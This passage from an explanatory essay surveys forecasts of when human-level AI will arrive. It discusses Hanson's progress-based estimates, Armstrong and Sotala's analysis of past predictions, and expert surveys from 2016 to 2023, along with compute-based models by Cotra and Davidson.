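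An advantage of Hanson's method is that he asks people about progress they have seen rather than about a machine nobody has seen. But "the distance to human ability" has no agreed scale, and the speed depends on the scale. Chess progress, for example, looks steady in rating points but rapidly accelerating in odds of winning. At constant speed, Hanson's 5–10% in twenty years implies another 3.5–7% between 2012 and 2026. Among the fields in his sample, that may be about right for robots that grasp objects, but it is very hard to believe for language processing.

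### Patterns in the forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns in the predictions. They started with 257 statements about AI's future made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and they reduced each of those dates to a single year. The experts' dates often differed by fifty years.

They tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, 12, or 22%, fell within five years of the expected death. If the gaps between predicted date and expected death were spread evenly over sixty years, about 17% would fall in that range by chance, so the data barely support the joke. People could still be predicting success within their own lifetimes, since a 35-year-old who says "in twenty years" expects to see it well before she dies.

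The predictions gave more support to another old joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. Such a date is near enough to make the work seem important but far enough off to spare the predictor embarrassment. An honest calculation can also produce it, because a thousandfold shortage of computing power takes 15 to 20 years to close at common doubling times of 18 months to two years.

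The paper also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like 15 earlier predictions that had already failed. People still cite this finding, but Katja Grace reported in 2016 that a spreadsheet error affected the comparison, so it is unsafe to rely on.

Muehlhauser gives a broader reason for caution. Of the 65 forecasts in a collection that grew out of the same search, 46 came from only three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Patterns in the sample may therefore reflect only who knew whom. He also found that confidence in human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. For about twenty years after 1973, most experts did not promise human-level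 AI, so it is an exaggeration to say that they have promised it in every decade and always been wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala have an argument against hardware forecasts that doesn't rely on statistics. They distinguish grind from insight. People can predict how long grind will take, such as finishing a video game or shrinking a transistor, because many small efforts average out, but they cannot predict when someone will have an idea. Mathematicians, for example, rarely try to say when a famous problem will be solved. Forecasts that use Moore's law to predict AI treat all the work as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala complain that forecasters often fail to show that no new insight is needed.

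The complaint was fair in 2012, and it applies directly to Moravec. Since then, some of the work that required insight has become a matter of training on large computers, though building models that reason at length still required new methods.

### What experts expect now

The 2016 survey also asked researchers directly when machines would reach human level. The median answer was 40 years, or 2056, the same date that Hanson's formula gives for their estimates of progress. When Grace and colleagues asked again in 2022, the median was about 2060, only about four years later than in the 2016 survey. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the median answer from 2,778 researchers was 2047, about 13 years earlier than in 2022.

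The size of that jump suggests that the earlier answers had little basis, and so does the effect of the question's wording. The 2047 date is for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. For automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the same survey's median was 2116. Answers that differ by 69 years depending on the phrasing are of little use for planning around a particular year, though the shift from one survey to the next does show which way opinion is moving. These replies also predate the reasoning models that made most of the progress on mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles.

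Some recent short-term forecasts underestimated progress. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on a test of competition mathematics. They expected the best model to get about 13% right by the middle of 2022, but it got 50%. Early AI scientists had predicted too much progress, but lowering every forecast to correct for hype would have made these forecasts even less accurate.

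Forecasts based on computing power have shifted more than those from surveys, and anyone can inspect the reasons. Two years after her 2020 report, Cotra had brought her own forecast forward by more than ten years, to about 2040. Correcting the growth rates in Davidson's version of the model, mainly the rate at which methods improve, moved its forecast from 2043 to 2030.

These models also show what would push the date back. The 2030 result requires effective compute to keep growing about tenfold a year, which budgets may not allow for long. If compute grows half as fast, the remaining time in the model doubles. The surveyed researchers, whose date was 2047, were asked only to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption, so nobody can say how far their date should move if spending on computing levels off in 2028.
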